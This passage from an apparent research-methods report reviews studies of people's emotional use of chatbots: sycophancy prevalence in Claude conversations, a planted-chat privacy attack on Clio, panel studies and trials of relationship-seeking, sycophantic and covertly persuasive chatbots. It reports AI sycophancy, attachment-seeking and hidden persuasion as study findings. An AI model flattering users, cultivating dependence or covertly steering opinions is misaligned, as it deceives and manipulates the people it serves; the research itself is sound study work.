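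Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how a prevalence estimate can help a company decide what to fix. Its researchers sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 6% of these, people asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships first because people asked about them often enough that the topic produced the most sycophantic conversations.

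This 9% is not comparable with Moore and colleagues' figure of more than 70%, which is a share of messages and includes ordinary encouragement. Anthropic used its classifier to detect excessive praise and a failure to disagree.

### Comparing samples from different dates

Emotional use of Claude did not necessarily double between 2025 and 2026, even though the estimates were 2.9% and 6%. The studies defined their categories differently, used different annotator models, and sampled users differently. Claude had also changed. Even the single week that Sharma and colleagues studied included several versions, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounting for about 62% of conversations and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 22%.

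A shift in topics can also change the overall rate of a problem, even if the model stays the same. Suppose that 8% of relationship conversations have a problem, compared with 1% of all others. If relationship conversations grow from 5% to 10% of use, the overall rate rises from 1.35% to 1.7%. A company can correct for this by calculating the rate for each topic, then combining the rates using the same mix of topics for both dates.

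To compare two dates fairly, a company would also need to label both samples with the same annotator and definitions, and report each model version separately. This is difficult if it has deleted the older conversations. It could keep a set of shared conversations and relabel them whenever it changes the annotator, to measure how much of any difference the new annotator caused.

### Privacy and control of the data

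Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a copy of the system on real public chats and invented medical ones. They planted chats designed to make private details appear in the published summaries. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they could recover the target's illness in up to 65% of cases. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the system processed more at once.

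Annamalai and colleagues did not attack the live system, and Anthropic questioned how feasible such an attack would be. In August 2026, the company announced a pilot in which outside researchers could run studies on Claude data using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. An outside audit for the pilot failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider that outside researchers, or people they know, might plant chats.

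The privacy risk comes mainly from written summaries. Estimating prevalence requires only counts, and a company can add a little random noise to these to hide any one person's contribution. It could publish the counts widely and restrict the summaries to fewer people. In safety investigations, Anthropic's safety staff can link Clio's results to individual accounts, and they turn off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. This helps them find people who break the rules, but it also makes the privacy of a chat depend on why the company is analysing it.

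The company also decides which questions researchers ask and whether to publish the answers. Anthropic published some unflattering results, including the rise in disempowerment potential, and Sharma and colleagues released their definitions and prompts so that others could repeat the study on different chatbots. But outsiders cannot check the rates without access to the conversations. They also cannot tell whether Claude is better or worse than its rivals until rival companies run the same analysis.

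### What happens outside the chat

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The figures could also include false alarms, because the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to help them refine the annotator's instructions.

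Labelling conversations one at a time also misses harm that builds up across them. If a random sample included one of the student's nightly chats, the screening model might discard it or the annotator might rate it as mild, and neither would have access to her chat from the night before.

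## Following users over time without assigning them to a chatbot

Researchers have to go back to the same person several times to find out whether someone like the student is seeing less of her friends than she did in September. A single survey can show that heavy users are lonelier than light users. Repeated surveys can also show whether the heavy use or the loneliness came first, and whether a person gets lonelier after her own use goes up. Participants choose which chatbot to use and how much, so researchers see ordinary use but cannot easily separate its effects from those of everything else in people's lives.

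### Interviews, diaries and panels

*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2022) interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks. Most of the relationships formed gradually, but people differed in how soon they began to confide in the chatbot, and technical faults drove some away. A second 12-week study, *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships* (2023), sent 28 users a questionnaire every two weeks. The range of topics sometimes narrowed as the relationship matured, and even talk about everyday activities could feel intimate. Mitchell and colleagues list this second study as a randomised controlled trial, but it was qualitative, so it shows how people experience a growing attachment but can't establish whether Replika changed their lives.

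Diaries rely less on memory than interviews do. For two weeks, *Generative Confidants* (2026) had people answer 12 questions within a few hours of each chat in which they had sought emotional support. They could also attach the transcript. Diaries take more effort, so samples tend to be small. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) interviewed 18 people who used chatbots for their mental health, and had eight people keep a diary for four weeks.

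If people fill in a diary only after a chat, researchers learn nothing about the evenings when they didn't use the chatbot. Prompts at set times of day fill this gap. In the 14-day study in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), participants checked in every morning and evening, as well as whenever they wanted to record something. Five of the 24 participants withdrew during the study. Because the researchers supplied the chatbot, the study is more useful for understanding the method than for learning how people ordinarily use chatbots.

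| Method | What it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated interviews | How a relationship develops and what it means to the user | How common the pattern is |
| Diary after each chat | What led to the chat and how it felt | Days without a chat |
| Prompts at set times | Changes in mood within a day | Slow changes, and people who tire of the prompts |
| Survey panel (the same questions to the same people) | Changes over months in large groups | Short-lived changes, and what the chatbot wrote |
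| Survey linked to donated chats | Whether people's descriptions of their use match their messages | People unwilling to share their chats |

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US users of Character.AI and linked the survey to 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 of them. Only 11.8% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the donated sessions. Some of that was role-play, so it does not always mean the user was seeking comfort.

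In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on wellbeing. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them more. But the researchers ran the survey only once, so the low wellbeing may have come before the companionship use. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship, which fits that explanation.

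### Choosing the interval, the participants and the follow-up

The right interval between surveys depends on how fast the harm is likely to develop. Researchers need to measure lost sleep daily but can wait months between measurements of lost friendships. If they survey people only in January and December, someone could become dependent on a chatbot in March and recover by August without either survey showing it. More frequent surveys would detect this, but they also give people more chances to drop out.

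Recruiting existing users is easy but leaves out people who quit a chatbot soon after trying it. Zhang and colleagues accepted only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, so they could not observe changes during that first month. Skjuve and colleagues instead looked for new users. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), they defined new users as people who had used Replika for eight weeks or less.

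Researchers also have to oversample heavy users and people in crisis, since a general sample contains few of either. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda, proposes following adolescents with suicidal thoughts, for example after a stay in a psychiatric ward. It recommends frequent survey prompts and a record of any treatment, because chatbot use may lead people to delay seeking professional help.

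Dropouts can distort the results even when most of them leave for mundane reasons. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Around 60% of the original group had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. More than nine in ten of the roughly 480 people still on the site took part. But heavier users were less likely to return, with odds about 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive use at the start.

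The researchers adjusted for this with a *Heckman correction*. They first estimated each person's chance of returning, then included a term based on that estimate in their main analysis. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel. The researchers used the number of tasks a person had already completed on Prolific. If people who complete more tasks are also lonelier, the correction could itself bias the results.

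Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers kept them in the analysis, counting their use as zero, and found similar results without them. Including them was sensible, since a study of only continuing users would miss anyone who quit because the chatbot made them miserable.

### Working out which came first

Suppose the student is lonelier and uses her chatbot more in December than in September. The chatbot may have made her lonelier, her loneliness may have led her to the chatbot (*reverse causation*), or the quarrel with her flatmate may have caused both. Fang and colleagues found a link between daily use and loneliness in a trial, but it has the same three possible explanations because participants chose how long to chat.

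A *cross-lagged panel model* uses the order of events to help separate the first two explanations. It consists of two equations:

loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × use last time + other influences on loneliness

use now = c × use last time + d × loneliness last time + other influences on use

The numbers a and c measure how far loneliness and use carry over from one survey to the next. The number b measures whether people who used the chatbot more at the previous survey are lonelier now than their earlier loneliness would predict, and d measures whether lonelier people go on to use it more. The last term in each equation covers everything else. These terms can be correlated, since one event may affect loneliness and use at the same time.

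The traditional version measures each score against the group average, so it mixes people who are always lonely with people who recently became lonely. The *random-intercept* version estimates each person's usual level and measures each score against that. For example, *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* used it to test whether patients had worse pain than usual before they had worse depression than usual. This version needs at least three surveys, because two can't separate a person's usual level from a temporary change.

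The two versions can give opposite answers. These figures are invented:

| Person | Measure | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hours of use a week | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ana | Loneliness (0–10) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | Hours of use a week | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | Loneliness (0–10) | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cara | Hours of use a week | 11 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
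| Cara | Loneliness (0–10) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

For all three people, between every pair of surveys, an hour more chatbot use than usual is followed by loneliness a point below its usual level, and an hour less is followed by a point more. For example, Ana used hers for an hour more than usual in the first survey, and her loneliness was a point below its usual level in the second. The averages instead suggest that chatbots make people lonely, since Cara uses hers most and is the loneliest.

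Fitting the first equation to the raw scores gives a b of about +0.26, so more use seems to lead to more loneliness. But fitting it to each person's deviations from their own average gives a b of −1. A real study would need hundreds of people and would estimate their usual levels instead of taking simple averages.

In real data, comparing people with each other can also give a different answer from following changes within each person. In *Beyond access*, a study of older adults in China, people who persistently used digital technology in fewer ways also tended to have persistently more symptoms of depression (correlation 0.56). But changes in a person's own use did not predict later changes in their symptoms (−0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10).

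The random-intercept model removes the influence of stable traits, such as shyness, but not of events that happen during the study. If breakups make people immediately use a chatbot more and feel lonelier for months, b will be positive even if chatbot use has no effect on loneliness. Researchers therefore need to ask about such events in every survey.

### What the panels found

Four panel studies have tested which comes first, chatbot use or distress. The oldest, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), used data from 2022. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in four Western countries. The other two are *Living with AI Companions* and a study of students, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026).

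| Study | Participants and length | How many stayed | What predicted what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Chinese adolescents, two surveys in 2022 | 3,843 of 5,057 (76%) | Depression predicted later dependence on AI (0.104), but dependence did not predict later depression (0.018) |
| Folk and Dunn | Adults, four surveys over 12 months | 979 of 2,149 completed all four (46%) | Emotional isolation predicted more social use of chatbots, and more use predicted more isolation |
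| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | US Character.AI users, two surveys about 12 months apart | 439 of 1,182 (37%) | Intensity of use at the start did not directly predict later wellbeing (−0.03) |
| Hu | Chinese vocational students, three surveys in one semester | 1,200 of 1,500 (80%) | Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness but more social anxiety |

The coefficients are in standard deviations. Huang and colleagues' 0.104 means that, among adolescents who were equally dependent on AI in spring, those who were one standard deviation more depressed at that time were about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent in autumn. By the guide that Huang and colleagues used, a cross-lagged effect between 0.07 and 0.12 is medium-sized.

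The evidence is strongest that distress leads to chatbot use, which Huang and colleagues and Folk and Dunn both found. Evidence that chatbot use leads to distress is more mixed. Huang and colleagues found no such effect, but they counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI, and most of their data predate ChatGPT. They also measured depression and anxiety, not loneliness, so their result doesn't contradict Folk and Dunn's.

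Folk and Dunn's results depend on the measure. More chatbot use predicted more loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not predict lower scores on a broader measure of social connection. Both measures came from the same participants, so the sample cannot explain the difference. Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is a more stable trait and so harder to change. This is plausible, but Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, so researchers should repeat the study with both measures and an analysis plan fixed in advance.

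The researchers also asked about major life events, such as moving house or a breakup. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people did not use chatbots more after such events. Major events are therefore a less likely explanation for the results, though smaller ones, such as a quarrel with a flatmate, could still have affected them.

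*Living with AI Companions* is weaker evidence of harm than its subtitle, "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction", suggests. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured all three in that same survey, so they could not tell which came first. They had not asked about time with others a year earlier, so they also could not tell whether it had fallen. The estimated effect of chatbot use on wellbeing through time with others was tiny, at about −0.02. Character.AI may also have changed during the year, but the researchers had no record of its updates, so they could not use a sudden change as a natural experiment.

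The two Character.AI studies also seem to disagree about heavy use, which was associated with higher wellbeing in 2025 and lower wellbeing in the 2026 follow-up. The measure is unlikely to explain the difference, because both studies used six questions from the same wellbeing scale. The difference may come from the statistical models, since the 2025 analysis separated heavy use from companionship, while the 2026 analysis examined each on its own and adjusted for earlier wellbeing. It may also come from the sample, because the follow-up lost many of the heaviest users.

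Hu found that students felt less lonely after feeling supported by a chatbot. This may not contradict Folk and Dunn's finding, because Hu measured how supported students felt rather than how much they used a chatbot, and someone can use one every night without feeling supported. Hu also relied on the traditional version of the model because the random-intercept version did not produce a stable answer. In the traditional version, lasting differences between students can look like change.

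Hu's data also have problems. Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of who was in which class, so the results probably look more certain than they are. The average depression score barely changed between the second and third surveys (12.39 to 12.45), which is hard to reconcile with the rise in the share of students above the cut-off for moderate symptoms, from 55.0% to 72.9%. Hu's study is weak evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness.

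### Using the results

A pattern of use can be a warning sign even if it doesn't cause what follows. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later (0.32) and confided in them more (0.28). A company could ask users whose use is rising how they are doing. It should not cut them off on this evidence, because some may be using the chatbot to get through a bad month.

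Researchers can also use panels to identify which users need protection. If lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots, companies should design for lonely users whether or not chatbots make anyone lonelier. Hu found that feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness mainly among students who already had good support from other people. If better studies confirm this, a company could not assume its chatbot makes up for a lack of support from other people.

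When researchers find a link between heavy use and less time with other people, they can also run a trial to test whether reducing people's use increases that time. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person. But 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so researchers would need a separate trial to study people who rely on a chatbot for company.

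## Randomised trials that last for weeks

Researchers can't easily tell from panel studies whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. They can find out with a *randomised controlled trial*, which assigns participants to conditions by chance, but only for the factors they randomise. If they randomly give people a warm or a cool chatbot and let them use it as much as they like, they can measure the effect of warmth, but their evidence on the effect of long hours is no better than a survey's.

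### Choosing what to randomise

Five trials show the range of designs. Fang and colleagues randomised how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* randomised how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, the topic, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* randomly assigned people to use the companion app Replika or play word games. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* randomised whether a chatbot agreed with people, stayed neutral or challenged them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against people's opinions on an economic policy.

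| Trial | People | What chance decided | Expected use | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and topic | 981 | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; free, personal or impersonal topics | At least 5 minutes a day | 4 weeks |
| Relationship-seeking | 2,028 | One of five strengths; emotional or political topics; memory or no memory | 5–10 minutes every weekday | 4 weeks |
| Companion app | 183 | Replika or word games | At least 10 minutes a day | 3 weeks |
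| Sycophancy | 1,364 | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | 12 conversations | 3 weeks |
| Covert persuasion | 3,160 | Covert arguments, no arguments, or one openly persuasive conversation at the end | At least 10 conversations a week | 8 weeks |

A trial's comparison group determines which effect the trial measures. Replika users and people who play word games both spend ten minutes a day typing on a device and answering researchers' questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the companion. Comparing a warm chatbot with a cool one isolates the effect of warmth, which a developer needs to know when choosing a tone. But that comparison would show no difference if both chatbots made people equally lonely.

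### Voice, topic and time spent

Fang and colleagues combined three modes with three kinds of conversation, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Two of the modes used a voice, one neutral and the other more expressive and emotionally engaging. The trial had a factorial design, which needs fewer participants than separate trials of mode and conversation would, because everyone counts towards both comparisons. Each mode therefore had about 327 people, as did each kind of conversation.

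In their summary of the latest version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of mode or topic on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, although the conversations did differ between the groups. In an earlier version, from March 2025, they reported that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, once the analysis adjusted for time spent.

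That adjustment could have created the difference. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day with the chatbot, and people who used the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while someone who spoke to the engaging voice for six minutes was about average. If keen users were growing lonelier for some other reason, comparing people with equal minutes would make typing look worse. Researchers can safely adjust for things they measured before the trial, such as starting loneliness, but adjusting for something the assignment changed can undo the benefit of randomising.

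Heavier users finished the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, whichever group they were in. This link is observational, despite the randomised trial, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, with averages from about one minute a day to almost 28. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not rule out other causes, since a quarrel in the second week, for example, could have increased both use and loneliness.

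To test how time spent chatting affects people, researchers would have to assign that time, for example by asking half the participants to chat for five minutes a day and half for thirty. Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI assistants took a similar approach.

### A dial for relationship-seeking

Most researchers change a chatbot's manner by giving it written instructions. This makes it hard to set a precise dose, and users can undo the instructions by asking the chatbot to behave differently. The relationship-seeking trial instead used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction:

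steered state = original state + λ × steering vector

The researchers made the vector from thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. A computer adjusted the vector's numbers until adding them made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting them made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The multiplier λ (lambda) controls the direction and strength of this effect, and the trial set it to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual. At 1 it was at its most personal and emotional, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

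Before the main trial, 297 people rated conversations at different settings of λ. They rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent. The team also simulated users who asked the model to change its manner partway through a conversation. Models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

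Turning up the relationship-seeking dial also raised the model's rate of sycophancy, from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5 in a separate test that used a slightly wider range than the trial. So people's greater attachment to the warmer versions could have come from the show of affection, the extra agreement or both. A developer who removed only the affectionate language might not eliminate all of the extra attachment.

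### What changed over four weeks

Of the 2,028 people who joined, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was about four points. People had tired slightly of the relationship-seeking versions and liked the relationship-avoiding ones more than they had at first. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A company that chose between the two after a single conversation would overestimate how much people would keep enjoying the relationship-seeking version.

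Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, relationship-seeking versions made people sadder about parting from the AI (by 6.04 points out of 100) and feel better understood (by about 10 points). During the month, sadness about parting rose in every group and feeling understood fell, and both changed faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end, people in the relationship-seeking groups were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

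Since people may exaggerate such feelings in a questionnaire, the researchers also looked at what participants chose to do. They told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. The 44% who chose to say goodbye had reported much more sadness about parting than the others (65.6 points compared with 35.9).

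People said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking versions, but also fairly often to the coldest one, so the rate of goodbyes did not clearly differ on average between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups. Saying goodbye is an imperfect measure of attachment, since 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

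The researchers found no measurable gain in psychosocial health after the month. They combined their questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking changed the emotional score by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and the social score by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Given these intervals, an average effect of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely in either direction.

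### Why the middle of the dial mattered

A *dose-response curve* shows how the size of an effect changes with the strength of an exposure. In this trial, many of the curves rose and then fell. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers suggest that people find a machine off-putting when it is too emotional or claims experiences it cannot have had.

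To allow for such a bend, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

outcome = a + b × λ + c × λ² + d × λ³ + other terms

With only the b term, the equation would give a straight line. The squared and cubed terms allow it to curve. For most of these outcomes, b was positive while c and d were negative, which pulls the curve down at high settings.

A trial with only the two extreme versions could have missed most of the effect. Suppose that sadness about parting averaged 40 points for the coldest version (−1), 50 for a moderately affectionate one (0.5) and 43 for the most affectionate (1) (invented figures). The two extremes would differ by three points, but the coldest and moderate versions would differ by ten. The curve also means that a developer who tries to make an extremely affectionate chatbot safer by making it moderately affectionate could make people more attached to it.

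The position of the peak is uncertain because the trial tested no settings between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased over time. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already close to the range in which attachment was strongest.

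### Comparisons that chance did not make

A second group of 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers recruited them from the same pool as the four-week group but did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People willing to chat every weekday for a month may, for instance, be more curious about AI or have more free time than people willing to chat once.

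This affects two prominent results. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. The rate after a month was 44%, which implies a rate of roughly 28% after one session. The comparison suggests that repeated use strengthens attachment, but differences in who joined could explain some of the gap.

The four-week study also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or UK politics. Those who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). To find out whether emotional conversations had harmed people or political ones had helped them, the researchers compared both groups with the single-session group. People who discussed politics had better emotional health than that group, by 0.09 standard deviations, while people who discussed emotional matters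 were about the same. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations are a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison that was not randomised. The paper also reports an interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for the 0.09 estimate, which is so lopsided that one of the figures may be a misprint.

### Number needed to harm

The *number needed to harm* is how many people must be exposed for one more person to show a bad outcome. It is the reciprocal of the difference in risk:

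number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

The relationship-seeking trial gives a figure of 23 for what the researchers call the "dependency profile", in which people grow sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. It also gives an odds ratio of 1.28, meaning that the odds of having the profile were 1.28 times as high with relationship-seeking versions as with relationship-avoiding ones. Assuming that 21% of people would have the profile without relationship-seeking, the calculation runs as follows:

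1. Convert 21% into odds: 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
3. Convert back into a risk: 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254, or 25.4%.
4. Take the difference, 0.254 − 0.210 = 0.044, and divide 1 by it to get about 23.

The starting rate makes a large difference, so nobody should apply the figure of 23 to another outcome or another group of users.

| Assumed risk without exposure | Risk with an odds ratio of 1.28 | Number needed to harm |
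|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 183 |
| 21% | 25.4% | 23 |
| 50% | 56.1% | 16 |

The estimate is also imprecise. The researchers tested only whether relationship-seeking increased the profile, and got a p-value of 0.025. This implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.0 to 1.64. With a starting rate of 21%, the number needed to harm could be as low as 11, or relationship-seeking could have caused almost no extra cases. The researchers found stronger evidence when they compared a relationship-seeking chatbot discussing emotional topics with a relationship-avoiding chatbot discussing political topics. The odds ratio for that comparison was 1.70 and the number needed to harm was 11.

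The word "harm" is misleading here because the dependency profile is not a diagnosis. Participants could fit the profile with very small changes in liking and sadness, even if they had not lost sleep, neglected friends or tried and failed to stop.

The profile partly repeats the finding that the appeal of warm chatbots fades. Sadness about parting tended to rise in every group as the study was ending, and 68% of participants grew sadder overall. Liking tended to fall with the warm versions and rise with the cool ones. Someone who came to like a warm chatbot slightly less and felt slightly sadder about parting with it would therefore count as showing signs of dependency. Researchers would need to follow these people for longer and compare them with the other participants to find out whether the profile predicts harm.

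### Replika compared with word games

The companion-app trial has a rare advantage because its comparison group did not use a chatbot for the daily task. After 21 days, the Replika users and the word-game players did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. But only 155 people completed the trial, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The trial is therefore evidence against a large average effect, but it provides little evidence about effects as small as those in the other trials.

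The researchers concluded that anthropomorphism was a key mechanism. People who wanted more social contact on the first day later saw Replika as more human-like, and those who did reported larger effects on their relationships. In a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a link passes through an intermediate step, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting contact and reporting an effect.

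This analysis is correlational because people were randomly assigned to use Replika, but not to find it more or less human-like. People who readily agree with statements might have rated Replika as more conscious and its effects as larger. There is some reason to suspect this, because people in the word-game group who attributed more human qualities to the games also tended to report larger effects on their relationships, although the pattern was weaker and did not last.

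People who saw Replika as more human-like mostly reported that it had helped their relationships, and their scores on the separate social health scale were no different, so the finding is weak evidence that seeing Replika as human-like causes harm. To test the mechanism, researchers would have to randomise something that changes this perception, such as how often Replika claims to have feelings, and check that the perception changes before the outcome does.

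### A chatbot that agrees and one that stays neutral

The sycophancy trial found a small social effect in three weeks. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who talked to the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

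The researchers suggest that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot makes ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison. Their mediation analysis fits this idea, but it has the same weakness as the Replika analysis, because how well understood people felt was not randomly assigned. They had also planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so another team should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

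The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 does not show which group changed, although the title suggests that human interaction became less satisfying. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it by helping people see a dispute from the other side. The group with no chatbot could have settled this, but it answered only the first and last surveys, and the researchers measured satisfaction weekly.

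This trial and the relationship-seeking trial also found different trends in how people felt towards a chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt slightly more understood as the weeks went by, even though it remembered nothing between sessions. In the relationship-seeking trial, people in every group felt less understood over time. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so either pattern could be typical of some products. This evidence does not justify extending a three-week trend to a year.

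### Letting people choose their own conversations

Researchers usually tell people in trials what to talk about. Velez and colleagues mostly let them choose, and found that this made a great difference. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of a commercial product, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

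The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a shift too small to distinguish from chance. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a ballot on the policy, these effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The figure of 0.034 comes from an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares everyone according to the group chance put them in, whether or not they received the treatment. This matters because 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which the policy came up. Simply leaving those people out would break the randomisation, since people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from people who talk to it about recipes. The researchers instead divided the effect by the increase in exposure that the assignment produced. Assignment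 raised the share of people who met at least one covert argument by 51 percentage points:

effect on people exposed because of the assignment = 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067

The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068. The calculation assumes that the secret instructions could change opinions only through those arguments. Even with this correction, the effect was less than a fifth as large as that of one open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as people whose chats offered few, but their opinions changed no more.

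This is good evidence that a test in which people must discuss a set subject can greatly overstate the effect a chatbot has when they choose their own. It also shows that repeated exposure does not always add up to a large effect. But the result may not carry over to emotional dependence. The covert group's chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, usually in a sentence or two, whereas a warm chatbot can be warm in every reply. Someone who seeks comfort from it every night also regularly gives it opportunities to respond warmly.

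### Paid use and ageing models

Participants in all five trials were paid, which changes how people use a chatbot. Fang and colleagues asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.32 minutes. In the companion-app trial, people earned a base payment of $110 plus a bonus for each week they used their app on five or more days, and they averaged 6.6 days a week. Outside a trial, someone who finds a chatbot dull stops using it, while someone like the student starts using it every night. Payment keeps bored users in the trial and gives keen users little reason to do more than the task requires, so these trials mostly measure the effects of brief, regular use.

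Payment affects every group in a trial equally, so it does not explain the differences between them, but it could distort the overall levels. For example, some of the sadness at the end of the relationship-seeking trial may have been about losing a pleasant source of income.

Long trials take so long to run and publish that the models they test may be out of date by the time the results appear. The relationship-seeking trial used a 2024 model, and Fang and colleagues and the sycophancy team used versions of GPT-4o. Velez and colleagues used newer models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Findings about a whole product become outdated quickly because nobody can tell which of its features caused the result. Findings about a single trait stay useful for longer because researchers can measure how much of that trait a new model shows, though they would still need to check that people respond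 to it in the same way.

### Why trials miss rare harms

The relationship-seeking trial had about 800 people in its relationship-seeking groups and about 800 in its relationship-avoiding groups. Those groups are large enough to study a common reaction such as sadness, but far too small to study psychotic episodes or suicide attempts. The table shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk.

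| Share affected without the exposure | Cases expected among 800 unexposed people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | About 200 |
| 1% | 8 | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | About 23,500 |

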